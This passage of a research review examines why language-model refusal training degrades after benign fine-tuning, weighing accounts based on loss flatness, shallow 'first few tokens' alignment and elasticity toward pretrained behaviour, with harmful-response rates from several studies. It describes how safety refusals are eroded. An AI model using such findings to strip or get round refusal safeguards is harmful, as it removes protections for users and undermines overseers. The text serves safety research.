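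Natural responses also had the advantage after training on school maths. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with natural responses and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals. Right after safety training, the two versions refused similar shares of harmless but sensitive requests (9.6% for the natural version and 9.2% for the fixed one). But before the later fine-tuning, 5.2% of the natural version's answers contained highly specific harmful details, compared with 4.0% for the fixed version.

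Natural responses are longer, more varied and more relevant to the request than stock phrases, and the original model assigns them a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of probability by using DPO to train a model on different selections from the same pool of safe answers. With the answers most probable under the original model, the harmful rate rose from 14.8% to 58.6% after benign fine-tuning. With the least probable ones, it rose from 12.9% to 65.8%. This is some evidence that probability matters, but the effect is small compared with the overall loss of safety.

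These results are compatible with a flatness account. Learning an unlikely phrase might create a sharper refusal loss than learning a likely response, in which case the curvature would come from the form of the refusal. But flatness alone wouldn't have predicted that wording mattered, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure curvature along the direction the weights moved in later fine-tuning. Natural responses may also conflict less with instruction data, because both respond at length to the particular request. That would reduce the slope of the refusal loss without necessarily reducing its curvature.

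### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argues that safety training mostly changes the opening of an answer, which may also make refusals fragile. Guan and colleagues use this idea to explain why harmless examples with very short answers damaged refusals more than examples with longer ones. Models trained on the short answers also became less useful, since they tended to give very short answers themselves.

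Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the 100 examples that raised harmfulness to 3.47 and 3.71 were chosen by a method that Guan and colleagues had adjusted to avoid favouring short answers.

This account explains how a model's behaviour can change a lot while its average loss barely changes. Suppose a refusal is 50 tokens long, and fine-tuning lowers the probability of its first token from 90% to 12%, leaving the others unchanged. The loss on the first token rises by 2, but the average loss over the whole refusal rises by only 0.04. The refusal loss would look flat by that average, although the model now usually starts its answer some other way. Predicting this failure would require measuring flatness on the opening tokens.

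One possible remedy is to train models to return to a refusal after an answer has begun unsafely. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three kinds of safe answer in each of their three models. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmful rate was higher with the remedy than without it in eight of the nine cases. For Llama with natural responses, it was 79.5% with the remedy and 60.6% without. This doesn't refute the idea that safety training is shallow, because the remedy put unsafe text into the training answers and often made models less safe even before the later fine-tuning.

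### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025) offers a broader explanation, which it calls elasticity. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues summarise it, fine-tuning makes an aligned model regress quickly because its pretraining data far outweigh its alignment data. In terms of the forgetting formula, this would explain why the behaviour is fragile and why the displacement tends to undo it. Elasticity also predicts that a model that stops refusing will behave more like the pretrained model, whereas flatness alone predicts only how much the refusal loss will rise.

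Two results fit this prediction. Bach and colleagues found that the harmless examples that damaged safety most also brought a model's predictions closer to those of the pretrained model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, safe answers to which the original model already assigned high probability survived somewhat better.

Further training doesn't always bring back the pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on 50,000 Orca examples left its refusals almost intact. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found almost no movement backwards along their safety direction, although one might expect such movement if fine-tuning simply reversed the safety training. But they derived that direction from an extra round of safety training, not the original one, and a model could return to its old behaviour without retracing its path through the weights.

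If the balance of data determines how well refusals last, more safety training should help. Guo and colleagues' models with 10,000 extra safety examples did end up safer than those with 256, but the measured curvature of the refusal loss had also fallen after training on the larger set, so the comparison can't separate the effects of elasticity and flatness. Neither explains why the models with 256 extra examples ended up less safe than those with none.
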